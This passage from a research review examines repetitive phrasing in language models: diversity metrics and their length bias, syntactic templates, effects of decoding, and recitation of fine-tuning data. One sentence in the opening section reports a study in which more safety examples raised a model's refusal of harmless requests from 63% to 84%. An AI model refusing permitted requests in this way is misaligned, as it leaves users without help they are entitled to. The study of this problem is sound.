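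Later studies have come close to testing this. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that write reports on chest CT scans. One fine-tuned system, CT-CHAT, gave the same "normal" report for 28.9% of test scans, whereas the most common template in the human reports covered 0.8%. For the paper's alternative, CLarGen, the figure was 1.8%. CLarGen uses a classifier to detect 18 kinds of abnormality, retrieves five existing reports with similar findings, and passes both to a medical language model that was not fine-tuned on the reports. It also found far more of the abnormalities, although its ROUGE-L score was lower (0.298 against 0.382). CLarGen differs from CT-CHAT in several ways, and the comparison did not include a system fine-tuned on filtered reports.

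Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, varied the amount of formulaic text in fine-tuning. The examples that teach chat models to refuse dangerous requests often use the same few phrases in their answers. In one of the three safety datasets they examined, only 4.8% of the word pairs in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general examples. As the share of safety examples in the training set rose from 0% to 40%, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 63% to 84%. But the model also saw more examples of refusing, so the repeated wording may not be the cause.

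The closest evidence to a direct count comes from fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most common four-word opening begins 2.7% to 4.4% of a typical model's stories, and up to 22% for the most repetitive model. Prompts asking for less clichéd writing mostly failed to reduce this concentration. Only a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases did better, halving the concentration in English but not in Spanish.

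*Antislop* (2025) includes a configuration that starts from phrases that are over-represented compared with human writing. Its first round bans the top 300 word pairs that also occur in a human corpus and 200 that never occur there, along with the same numbers of three-word runs. This kind of training does not filter the examples by how often their phrases occur, so the list can include phrases that are rare in the training data, which a limit on training counts would miss.

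Developers filter fine-tuning data for repeated text, though usually for reasons other than preventing verbatim repetition. To train a model that imitates users, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removes every conversation whose first message contains a seven-word run found more than 100 times in the collection. This reduces 474,405 English conversations to 301,396. Choubey and colleagues' procedure would have kept some examples of each run, but this filter removes them all because it is meant to discard requests that many users had copied and pasted.

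According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed training data containing creature words after its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. It also removed a reward signal that favoured those words, so the effect of filtering the data alone is unknown.

Filtering has a clearer effect on the recitation of training text. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines 177 email addresses that models had memorized during fine-tuning. After the training text that shared names with those addresses was removed and the models were retrained, only 10 of the addresses were still memorized. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) also reduced memorization substantially by removing the sequences a classifier had ranked most likely to be memorized.

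## Chat models against human writers, and how text length distorts the scores

Most of the systems described so far are small summarizers that learned a single task. Chat models are also fine-tuned, but on examples that pair many kinds of request with a good answer, a process called instruction tuning. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, which first appeared in 2024, Shaib and colleagues compared six such models with journalists. The models, which date from 2022 and 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2, a version of T5 called Flan-T5, Mistral, StableLM and StableBeluga. Each summarized 500 randomly chosen articles from CNN/Daily Mail and another 500 from XSum.

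### Three scores for a collection of texts

Shaib and colleagues released a free Python package, called diversity, that calculates about ten published scores for any collection of texts. Most of the scores rise and fall together, so the researchers recommend reporting three that overlap little.

The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs joined into one file, divided by the size of that file after compression with gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and gets a higher ratio. Gzip searches only about the previous 32,000 characters, or roughly a hundred news summaries, so the result depends a little on the order of the texts.

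Self-BLEU uses BLEU to measure the word overlap between every pair of outputs, then averages the results. A collection of 500 texts has 124,750 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the collection's size. Shaib and colleagues estimated that pairwise scores like this would take 48 to 800 hours to calculate for about 50,000 texts.

The third is a version of Salkar and colleagues' repetition score:

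$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} N_i + 1\right)$$

Here D is the collection, k is the number of four-word runs in text d, and N_i is the number of other texts that contain the i-th run. This version counts only four-word runs and only other texts, and it averages the scores over the collection to give each system one number.

### A repetition score that mostly measures length

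The table gives the results for CNN/Daily Mail. The human texts are the journalists' summaries and the first three sentences of each article, a common baseline for news summaries. The "ln(words − 2)" column is calculated from the mean length alone.

| Text | Mean words | Repetition score | ln(words − 2) | Repetition score at equal length | Compression ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
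| Human summaries | 52 | 3.84 | 3.91 | 2.76 | 2.19 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 2.76 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 2.76 | 2.29 |
| Flan-T5 | 64 | 3.61 | 4.12 | 2.78 | 2.29 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 4.47 | 4.49 | 2.77 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 2.85 | 2.96 |
| Mistral | 115 | 4.69 | 4.73 | 2.81 | 2.32 |
| StableLM | 133 | 4.94 | 4.87 | 2.88 | 2.39 |

Shaib and colleagues warn that repetition scores don't support reliable conclusions unless text length is taken into account. By these scores, StableLM looks the most repetitive of the models and GPT-4 looks almost human, but the full news articles, which average 452 words, score 6.22, far above any model.

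Text length strongly affects this score. A text of w words contains w − 3 four-word runs. If each run had a count of 1, the score would be ln(w − 3 + 1) = ln(w − 2). The scores in six of the eight rows are within 0.07 of that value.

This pattern is expected if the software counts each summary among the texts that contain its runs. Under the written definition, a summary that shares nothing with the others scores 0, and an average of 3.84 would require the runs of a typical human summary to appear about 46 times in the other 499 summaries. That is implausible, since 31% of the human summaries in Salkar and colleagues' much larger CNN/Daily Mail set shared no run with any other. The published scores therefore almost certainly count the summary itself. If so, the aspirin sentence in the earlier toy example would score ln 4 = 1.39 instead of 0, although it shares nothing with the other three.

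Most of each score therefore reflects text length. GPT-4's summaries are three or four words longer than the journalists', which alone would produce its 0.07 lead.

### Why two models looked more varied than people

Longer texts should score higher, but Flan-T5 scored below the human summaries while writing more words. Llama-2 likewise scored below the articles' first three sentences. Shaib and colleagues single out the repetition score as the only one that made a model look more varied than a shorter human text on this dataset. (By the printed figures, a comparison based on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, also favours Flan-T5. But they found that BERTScore hardly distinguishes any of the sources.)

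They do not explain the result, but uneven summary lengths probably do. The score averages logarithms, and a very short text lowers an average of logarithms by more than an equally extreme long text raises it. Suppose two systems never repeat a phrase and both average 62 words. One always writes 62 words and scores ln 60 = 4.09. The other alternates between 12 and 112 words and scores

$$\frac{\ln 10 + \ln 110}{2} = 3.50$$

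The second system looks more varied, although neither repeats anything. Repeated phrases can only push a score up, so scores as far below ln(words − 2) as those of Flan-T5 and Llama-2 must come from variation in text length. The compression ratio avoids this problem because it treats the whole collection as one text. It puts both models on the more repetitive side of the human texts.

### Cutting texts to equal length

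To remove the effect of length, Shaib and colleagues cut all the texts for an article to the length of the shortest one. Flan-T5 and Llama-2 then scored slightly higher on repetition than both human texts, so their apparent advantage disappeared. GPT-4 scored about the same as the human texts. Every model had a higher compression ratio than the human summaries.

On XSum, GPT-4 and StableBeluga both had a compression ratio of 2.21 at equal length, slightly below the 2.23 of the journalists' summaries. In this comparison, the two models are exceptions to Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that model text is less varied than human text.

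Text length can also change how datasets rank on repetition. Shaib and colleagues scored five instruction datasets used to fine-tune chat models. Open Assistant had the second-highest repetition score (3.97) before they controlled for length and the lowest (1.74) afterwards. Unnatural Instructions, written largely by a language model, had by far the highest score both times (9.87 and 5.60).

The equal-length scores of about 2.76 imply that the shortened CNN/Daily Mail texts had only about 18 words, so the comparison covers little more than each summary's first sentence. Before the texts were shortened, Mistral and StableBeluga had Self-BLEU scores of 0.036 and 0.047, while no other model scored above 0.002. Afterwards both scored 0, probably because the wording their summaries shared came after the cutoff.

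Shaib and colleagues also consider the method impractical for published research and leaderboards. A new system that writes shorter texts changes the cut-off for all the others, which means recalculating every earlier score. That is impossible if the earlier outputs are no longer available. They recommend reporting text length next to the scores and not comparing scores for texts of different lengths.

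The problem disappears when writers produce texts of similar length. In an earlier experiment that Shaib and colleagues rescored, people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with a later model from the same family, and the average length in each group was between 370 and 375 words. Essays written alone had the lowest repetition score (5.87) and those written with the later model had the highest (5.97). The compression ratio and Self-BLEU gave the same order.

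### Collections of different sizes

The number of texts in a collection also distorts the results. Each additional text adds another chance of a match, so the self-repetition rate rises with the size of the collection.

Suppose a writer begins every summary with one of 5,000 stock openings, chosen at random. The chance that a given summary shares its opening with at least one of the other n − 1 summaries is

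$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table applies this to collections the size of the medical and CNN/Daily Mail test sets.

| | 470 summaries | 11,490 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repetition rate | 9% | 90% |
| Average number of other summaries with the same opening | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Share of summaries that use any one opening, on average | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The writer's habits are the same in both columns, but the self-repetition rate is ten times as high in the larger collection. Salkar and colleagues' human rates for CNN/Daily Mail (0.69) and the medical reviews (0.88) are therefore not directly comparable, and the gap between them would probably be wider if the collections were the same size.

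The phrase rate does not depend on collection size in this way, but the rate of the *most repeated* phrase does when all the phrases are rare. By chance, the most common opening would probably appear two or three times among the 470 summaries (about 0.5%) and nine or ten times among 11,490 (less than 0.1%). Chance repetition of this size does not matter for a phrase that appears in 65% of a system's summaries, but it could easily account for a human figure such as 1.5%, which is seven summaries out of 470.

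A fair comparison can draw random samples of the same size from each collection, for example 470 summaries at a time, and average the rate over many samples. If the system and the people wrote texts of similar length for the same inputs, their collections are already about the same size.

### Phrase counts for newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count repeated wording in text from chat models, but only some include human text, and those that do differ in how closely it matches the model text.

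*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compares two general collections of about 8 million words and punctuation marks each, one written by people and one by various language models. The phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text, or about 348 and 109 times per million. The machine text is also less varied overall, with a ratio of different four-word runs to all four-word runs of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for the human text.

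Massaro kept the two collections the same size, which matters because this ratio falls as a collection grows. But the human texts are a random sample, not answers to the models' prompts. If many of the machine texts answer the same few prompts, they will share phrases because they share subjects. The figures are also totals of occurrences, not of texts containing the phrase, so a few texts could account for many of the occurrences.

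The same study compares about 31,000 words of a memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 from a person's prompts with about as many from the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American autobiography. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in the ChatGPT memoir, while the most frequent three-word phrase in Adams, "he could not", occurs 22 times. The ratio for four-word runs was 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for Adams. One book of each kind is too little to generalize from, and a book about being an AI has an obvious reason to use the phrase "as an AI".

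Story openings have no human baseline yet. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* pooled the stories of 20 models and found that "in the heart of" begins 1.5% of the English ones. A typical model's most common opening reaches 2.7% to 4.4%, but the pooled figure is lower because the most common opening differs between models. Of the 20 models, 13 used "in the heart of" as an opening and 11 used "in a quiet village". One of the researchers reviewed the 80 most common sentence openings in English and Spanish and judged 60 to be clichés of machine writing, 4 to be legitimate, such as "once upon a time", and 16 to be uncertain. This is one reader's judgement of phrases taken from machine text, and counting the same phrases in human stories would give stronger evidence. The prompts may also have affected the openings, since every story had to include five given pictures in a fixed order.

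D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models were more alike than stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. They compared the narratives, not the wording, so two stories could count as very similar without sharing a phrase.

Models often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces this recurring element to training examples. Only about 3,053 (3.9%) of the 78,958 stories in the later training stages of Olmo 3 contain one or more of 11 unusual words typical of the Elias stories, yet such elements disproportionately influence what the model writes. The Cochrane summarizers similarly amplified wording that was uncommon in their training summaries.

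### The same phrases from different models

Different models can also produce the same wording. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Asked for a short description of slim phone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

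These are examples, and the study does not count how often such matches occur. Its main figures, similarities of 71% to 82% between models, come from comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so two responses can be highly similar without sharing a phrase. The study also compares responses to the same request, which share a subject and often a format, so it does not measure self-repetition.

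Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested how much of the similarity between responses comes from answering the same request. Among pairs of responses that answered one request with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity score above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for repetitive responses. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

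Schaeffer and colleagues also counted content directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4% (some responses offered several metaphors). The river is an old comparison, and neither study asked people for a metaphor about time, so these results can't show how far 80% is above the human rate.

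### Phrases copied from examples in the prompt

Some studies count overlap with "training" texts that are part of the prompt. These texts are in the model's input while it writes and do not change its parameters, so the overlap is copying from the input and does not show what the model learned in fine-tuning.

In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 short descriptions of scientific papers that other researchers had written for annotated bibliographies. They put five of these in the prompt, with their abstracts, and asked five open-weight models to summarize the other 35,621 abstracts in the same way. Their "training set copy rate" is the percentage of a summary's three-word sequences that also occur in those five examples.

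Most summaries had a rate of zero. The share with at least one matching run ranged from 4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss to 13% for Llama 4, and at most about 1% of any model's summaries had a rate above 10%. Extreme cases were rare, but in one DeepSeek-R1 summary every run came from the examples.

Lyu and Ke interpret this as copying by all five models, but they don't report a comparable figure for human summaries. Three-word runs match easily, especially when summaries often start with formulas such as "This paper shows how". Checking the 35,621 human summaries against the same five examples would provide a baseline. The models also wrote longer summaries than people, who averaged 25 words. Gemma 3 averaged 29 words and Qwen3 averaged 153. A longer summary has more chances to match a run, but each match makes up a smaller percentage of the text, so length can push the score up or down.

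Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, have a better human baseline. They took six Amazon reviews from each of 100 people who wrote in a consistent style. They gave six models three reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. One version of the prompt was simple, and the other added guidance on style and a strong instruction not to copy. Software for comparing writing styles accepted 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews as the target author's work, and at most 2.5% of any other model's.

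Gupta and Ishihara then counted the sentences that each new review shared word for word with the three reviews in its prompt. For the human baseline, they compared three of each person's reviews with the other three.

| Writer | Identical sentences, simple prompt | Identical sentences, prompt that forbids copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 690 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 2 |
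| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 3 |
| People, between their own reviews | 58 | |

Gemini seemed good at imitating the author largely because it reused the author's sentences, such as "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great". The other five models reused fewer sentences than people do. Text length has little effect on this comparison, because Gupta and Ishihara trimmed all the reviews to about 700 words.

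The raw counts make human reuse look too high relative to the models because the human reviews went through more comparisons. Comparing three reviews with three others gives nine pairs per person, or 900 in all. Each model wrote 200 reviews per prompt, and comparing each with the three in its prompt gives 600 pairs. Per 100 pairs, people reused about 6 sentences and Gemini reused 124 with the simple prompt. Gemini's rate is therefore about 19 times the human rate, compared with 13 times in the raw counts. DeepSeek's 47 sentences come to about 8 per 100 pairs, which is slightly above the human rate, although its raw count is below the human one.

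## Repeated grammatical patterns and their source in the training data

The counts so far cover only identical wording, so they miss a system that fills the same sentence frame with different words each time. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, count the frames. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

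Shaib and colleagues call a sequence like this a syntactic template. Their software tags every word in a collection with one of 36 standard part-of-speech labels and lists the label sequences that recur most often. For each model, they kept the 100 most common sequences. In the film summaries, the rarest of these occurred four times.

The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Templates per word is the average number of templates per text divided by the average number of words per text. Like runs of words, templates can overlap. Identical phrases normally get identical labels, so both measures also count verbatim repetition and cannot distinguish it from reuse of a grammatical pattern with different words.

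### Film reviews, news and medical reviews

Nine instruction-tuned models, from the small OLMo-7B to GPT-4o, summarized 500 inputs from each of three collections: Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, CNN/Daily Mail articles, and the studies behind Cochrane reviews. The models received a short instruction and no fine-tuning on these tasks. The table covers templates six labels long.

| | Film reviews | News | Medical reviews |
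|---|---|---|---|
| Template rate, human summaries | 46.4% | 36.0% | 83.3% |
| Template rate, average of the models | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Templates per word, human summaries | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Templates per word, range of the models | 0.041–0.151 | 0.024–0.042 | 0.011–0.052 |
| Mean words, human summaries | 25 | 58 | 74 |
| Mean words, range of the models | 93–204 | 133–177 | 70–561 |

Text length inflates the template rates, as it did the repetition scores. A 25-word film summary contains 20 runs of six labels, while OLMo's average of 194 words contains 189. Human news writing shows how strong the effect is, because 98.4% of the full articles contain a template but only 36.0% of the journalists' summaries do. (The film reviews that the models had to summarize are a puzzling exception. They averaged 668 words per film, yet only 29.3% of these inputs contained a template.)

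Templates per word are therefore the better comparison, and they change the results on two of the three tasks. On film reviews, OLMo, Mistral and GPT-4o use 0.041 to 0.043 templates per word, barely above the human 0.040, so most of their lead in the template rate comes from their longer texts. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B use three to four times as many templates per word as people. On medical reviews, only Llama-2-13B (0.052) and Alpaca-7B (0.051) exceed the human figure. GPT-4o uses less than a quarter as many templates per word as people, although 95.7% of its very long medical reviews contain a template.

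The models differ most consistently from people in news, where all nine use about two to three times as many templates per word as the journalists.

Cochrane reviewers have a high rate of repeated templates partly because they follow guidelines on how to write a review. Most models exceeded that rate only when Shaib and colleagues counted templates of six labels or more. The gap between models and people appears mainly in longer sequences, as it did in Wang and colleagues' count of exact phrases.

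*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) also uses the template rate and templates per word to measure how formulaic a text is. But a high score does not mean that readers dislike the text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared readers' ratings of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories with seven automatic scores, including these two. Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. In the strongest positive one, 0.29, readers tended to rate stories with more repetitive grammar as more elaborate, the opposite of what might be expected.

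### What sampling changes

Greedy decoding could cause some of the repeated frames. Shaib and colleagues tested ten decoding settings on OLMo-7B for film summaries and open-ended writing, where the model gets only a start-of-text marker. The table gives the template rate for six labels.

| Decoding | Open-ended text | Film summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 97.0% |
| Default sampling | 75.5% | 96.6% |
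| Temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 | 71.8–75.4% | 96.6–97.4% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 | 71.0–77.2% | 95.8–97.8% |

The large fall from 100% to about 74% in open-ended text starts from an artificial baseline, because under greedy decoding a model that starts from the same empty prompt writes the same text every time. The compression ratios confirm this, since the labels of the greedy texts shrank by a factor of about 700, compared with about 6 for the sampled ones. When OLMo instead continued different passages from its pre-training data, greedy decoding gave a template rate of 82.6%.

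For summaries, the rate is so close to its maximum that it would hardly show a change. The number of templates per word is a more sensitive measure, and it stayed between 0.039 and 0.043 in all ten settings. Greedy decoding therefore does not explain the frames in OLMo's film summaries. The instruction and the input seem to determine the form of the text before the model starts choosing words. The test covered a narrow range of temperatures, though, and much higher ones might have broken up the frames but made the summaries somewhat worse.

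Sampling does not amplify a phrase if the model's probabilities match the training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that the two do not quite match in three families of open models. They gave OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo the first three to five tokens of passages from the models' own training data, then compared the next two to four tokens with the originals. For OLMo, the share of distinct token pairs was 0.71 in the original text, 0.56 with plain sampling, 0.52 with nucleus sampling and 0.28 with greedy decoding. Sampling restored much of the variety lost in greedy decoding, but even plain sampling fell short of the original text, so the decoding rule cannot be the whole cause. The continuations were too short to show whether the models also reuse sentence frames.

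### Tracing OLMo's templates

OLMo's developers published its training data, including Dolma, a pre-training collection of about three trillion tokens. Shaib and colleagues took a random sample of 10 billion tokens from it, labelled each word's part of speech and listed the 50,000 most common six-label sequences. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also ranked higher, with a median rank of about 338 against 9,651 for the other sequences.

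The abstract rounds these shares to 76% and 35% and describes the comparison sequences as human-authored text. That wording suggests a human baseline, but the experiment has none. A template is by definition a frequent sequence, and a sequence that is frequent in one large body of English is likely to be frequent in another. The templates in human-written film summaries might well match the list just as often, but nobody has checked. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), only 15 of the 50 most common templates in the model-written responses were less frequent in the human paragraphs, which suggests that most of these frames are ordinary.

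Shaib and colleagues also studied when OLMo learned the templates, using copies of the model that its developers had saved during pre-training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text more easily. A perplexity of 200 is like choosing among 200 equally likely words at every step. In the first copy, trained on only 4 billion tokens, text that fitted a template already had an average perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other six-word sequences. The gap lasted for the rest of pre-training.

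Shaib and colleagues conclude that OLMo learns its templates early in pre-training and that later training does not overwrite them. The evidence supports a modest version of this, since even after fine-tuning and preference training, OLMo-7B Instruct still writes in frames that are common in Dolma. But they did not compare its template rate with that of the model before fine-tuning, so they cannot tell whether the later training made the frames more or less frequent.

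### Frames from pre-training, wording from fine-tuning

The OLMo result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that up to 90% of a medical summarizer's repeated phrases occur in its fine-tuning summaries, because the OLMo search was for frames and theirs was for exact words. The phrase "there is insufficient evidence to support the use of" has the same nine labels as "there is ample room to expand the list of". Pre-training text on any subject can teach a model that frame, while the Cochrane summaries used for fine-tuning teach it which words to put there.

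The medical summarizers were trained on several thousand Cochrane conclusions, whereas OLMo and the other chat models were given only an instruction. This may be why OLMo's medical reviews contained a template less often than the reviewers' did (74.0% against 83.3%), even though OLMo's were twice as long.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model grammatical frames. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 chat models on 21,606 simple facts, using a different grammatical frame for each subject. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual frame, but only 40% in a frame used for another subject. When the researchers kept the frame and replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. The experiment shows that a model can come to rely on a frame after seeing it tied to one subject in fine-tuning. It does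 not show that models repeat frames in their output, because the dataset was artificial and the frames were in the prompts.

### How instruction tuning changes the frequency of patterns

A model can learn a pattern in pre-training and start to overuse it later. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the person's own continuation. They counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar in more than 8,000 texts. The Llama 3 models without instruction tuning used most features at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o wrote clauses like "leaning on his agility" 5.3 times as often as people.

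This fits the tracing result, because such clauses are also common in ordinary English and would appear on a list of frequent patterns whether a model used them as often as people do or five times as often.

Instruction tuning seems to reduce a model's word-for-word overlap with pre-training-style text, the opposite of pre-training's effect. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had models continue the same human-written passages before and after instruction tuning, and kept only continuations similar in length to the human ones. They then searched a large collection of pre-2023 text for matching runs of words. In all five genres, from news to fiction, the human text matched the collection most and the instruction-tuned models' text matched it least. The human figure is probably too high, since the collection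 may contain some of the passages themselves, but that does not affect the comparison between the two versions of a model. Instruction tuning also made the models' text more recognizable to AI detectors.

Studies of news writing also find a narrower range of grammar in newer models. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) analyses sentences with a hand-built grammar of English and scores how evenly a writer uses the available constructions. Human journalists scored 3.342, and models from 2023 without instruction tuning scored between 3.221 and 3.284. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and a newer Mistral model) and found that they used less varied grammar than the older models. *New York Times* journalists had barely changed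 between the two samples.

The newer models also wrote fewer short sentences than the journalists: only 1% to 4% of their sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 32% of the journalists'. However, Gude and colleagues told the newer models to write a paragraph of several sentences, whereas the older models continued from a headline and three words. The two groups also differ in size and training data. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of the same model family before and after instruction tuning shows its effect more clearly.

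GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024. *SlopBench* (2026) covers more recent models but counts exact repeated openings, a simpler measure that misses grammatical patterns repeated with different words.

### Reciting a pattern with different words

Shaib and colleagues also used the labels to extend the usual recitation test, in which researchers give a model the start of a training text and check whether it continues word for word. They gave OLMo-7B the first 50 tokens of passages from Dolma and let it continue with greedy decoding. An exact match required the same words as the original, while a pattern match required only the same labels. On average, 5.3% of the passages matched exactly and 6.4% matched by pattern. Every exact match is also a pattern match, so the looser test added about 1.1 percentage points.

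In the added cases, OLMo typically changed numbers or swapped in synonyms. It changed the rent in a property listing from $5.94 to $13.92 per square foot, and it changed "hop back and into a lucky date with her" to "jump back and into some date with her". Shaib and colleagues interpret such cases as memory of a text's style.

A simpler explanation may be that OLMo recited other versions of these sentences exactly. The original of the second example reads like spam made by a synonym-swapping program. Such programs usually create many versions of the same article, so Dolma may contain one with "jump". Property websites likewise publish the same sentence with a different price for each town. Searching Dolma for OLMo's exact wording would settle the question.

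Shaib and colleagues drew the test passages from the 50,000 most common 100-token sequences in their sample, and models are much more likely to recite text they have seen many times. Neither percentage is therefore an estimate of how much of the training data OLMo can recite.

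## How much fine-tuning text current models can recite

The recitation test shows which training texts a model has memorized. Shaib and colleagues used a version of it when they gave OLMo the start of passages from Dolma. In the usual form, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model gets 50 tokens of a training passage and passes only if the next 50 tokens it generates match the original exactly.

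The test measures what a model can reproduce when given the opening of a training passage, while a count of repeated phrases measures what a system writes in ordinary use. A model might recite thousands of training passages in the test but never write any of them for a user, because no user would type the openings. A summarizer could also write "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" for every review and recite none of its training summaries, since eight matching words are too few to pass the test.

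The test needs long endings because a model can often guess a short one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measures how often this happens by running the same test on text from outside the training data. On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B completed unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as ones from its training data. For 50-token endings, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives the first paper's rates as 0.02% for unseen text and 0.74% for training text, so guessing accounts for about 3% of the matches at that length.

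Exact matching is also strict, because one changed word makes a passage count as not recited. Looser measures give partial credit. For example, *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measures the share of n-grams that match between the model's continuation and the original, in any order.

### Recitation after one pass of fine-tuning

In November 2026, Borkar and colleagues published a large set of recitation tests on fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned three small base models, Pythia (1.4 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion) and Llama-3.2 (1 billion), on one million 128-token passages from each of six sources, making one pass through the passages. They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and had them generate the next 50 with greedy decoding.

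Even before fine-tuning, a base model can sometimes complete a passage, such as a widely copied software licence. Borkar and colleagues removed such passages from their main analysis to study only what the models had memorized in fine-tuning.

| Source | Pythia | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.048% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.061% | 0.16% |
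| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.82% | 0.69% |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 3.97% | 3.23% |
| WildChat (conversations with ChatGPT) | 4.09% | 4.60% | 6.12% |
| Enron (company emails) | 4.59% | 2.94% | 4.11% |

How much text a model recites depends far more on the source of the text than on the model. Pythia recited emails about 300 times as often as web pages, while the three models never differed by much more than a factor of three on the same source.

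Much of this difference probably comes from duplicates. Borkar and colleagues also ran a looser test on Qwen, accepting any continuation with a BLEU score of at least 0.75 against the original. Only 1.9% of the WildChat passages passed, compared with 4.60% in the table. Every exact match also passes the looser test, so the two figures must come from different sets of passages. The set for the looser test excluded duplicates and near-duplicates. About three times as many passages passed the looser test as the exact one, which puts the exact rate for distinct WildChat passages at around 0.6%.

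The passages that Borkar and colleagues print as examples are mostly boilerplate. Pythia recited cookie notices and a property database's copyright notice from web pages, as well as the legal text at the front of Project Gutenberg's e-books.

These experiments continued ordinary next-word training on raw text rather than teaching the models a task such as summarization. The choice of task may also affect memorization. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning for summarization and dialogue increased memorization much more than question answering or sentiment classification did, both in a T5 model and in a small GPT-Neo model. Its definition of memorization includes paraphrases and borrowed ideas as well as verbatim copies.

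### Recited passages share wording with other training passages

Borkar and colleagues found that recited passages share far more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages do. Because some passages are easier to learn than others, they compared only passages that were about equally easy for the base model.

They measured this with the loss, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For each passage, they recorded the base model's loss, trained the model on that passage alone for one step, recorded how far the loss fell, and then discarded the update. They matched each recited passage with unrecited ones that had nearly the same starting loss and drop in loss, usually within about 10%.

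Next they counted how often each run of eight tokens in the 50-token ending occurs elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, and added up the counts. The table gives the median totals for Pythia. A passage was "learned quickly" if its loss fell more than that of at least three quarters of the passages with a similar starting loss, and "learned slowly" if it fell less than that of at least three quarters.

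| Source | Learned quickly: recited | Learned quickly: not recited | Learned slowly: recited | Learned slowly: not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 539 | 34 | 43 | 5 |
| Books | 1,400 | 23 | 708 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 4,700 | 35 | 1,500 | 38 |
| Code | 7,300 | 2,600 | 9,700 | 229 |
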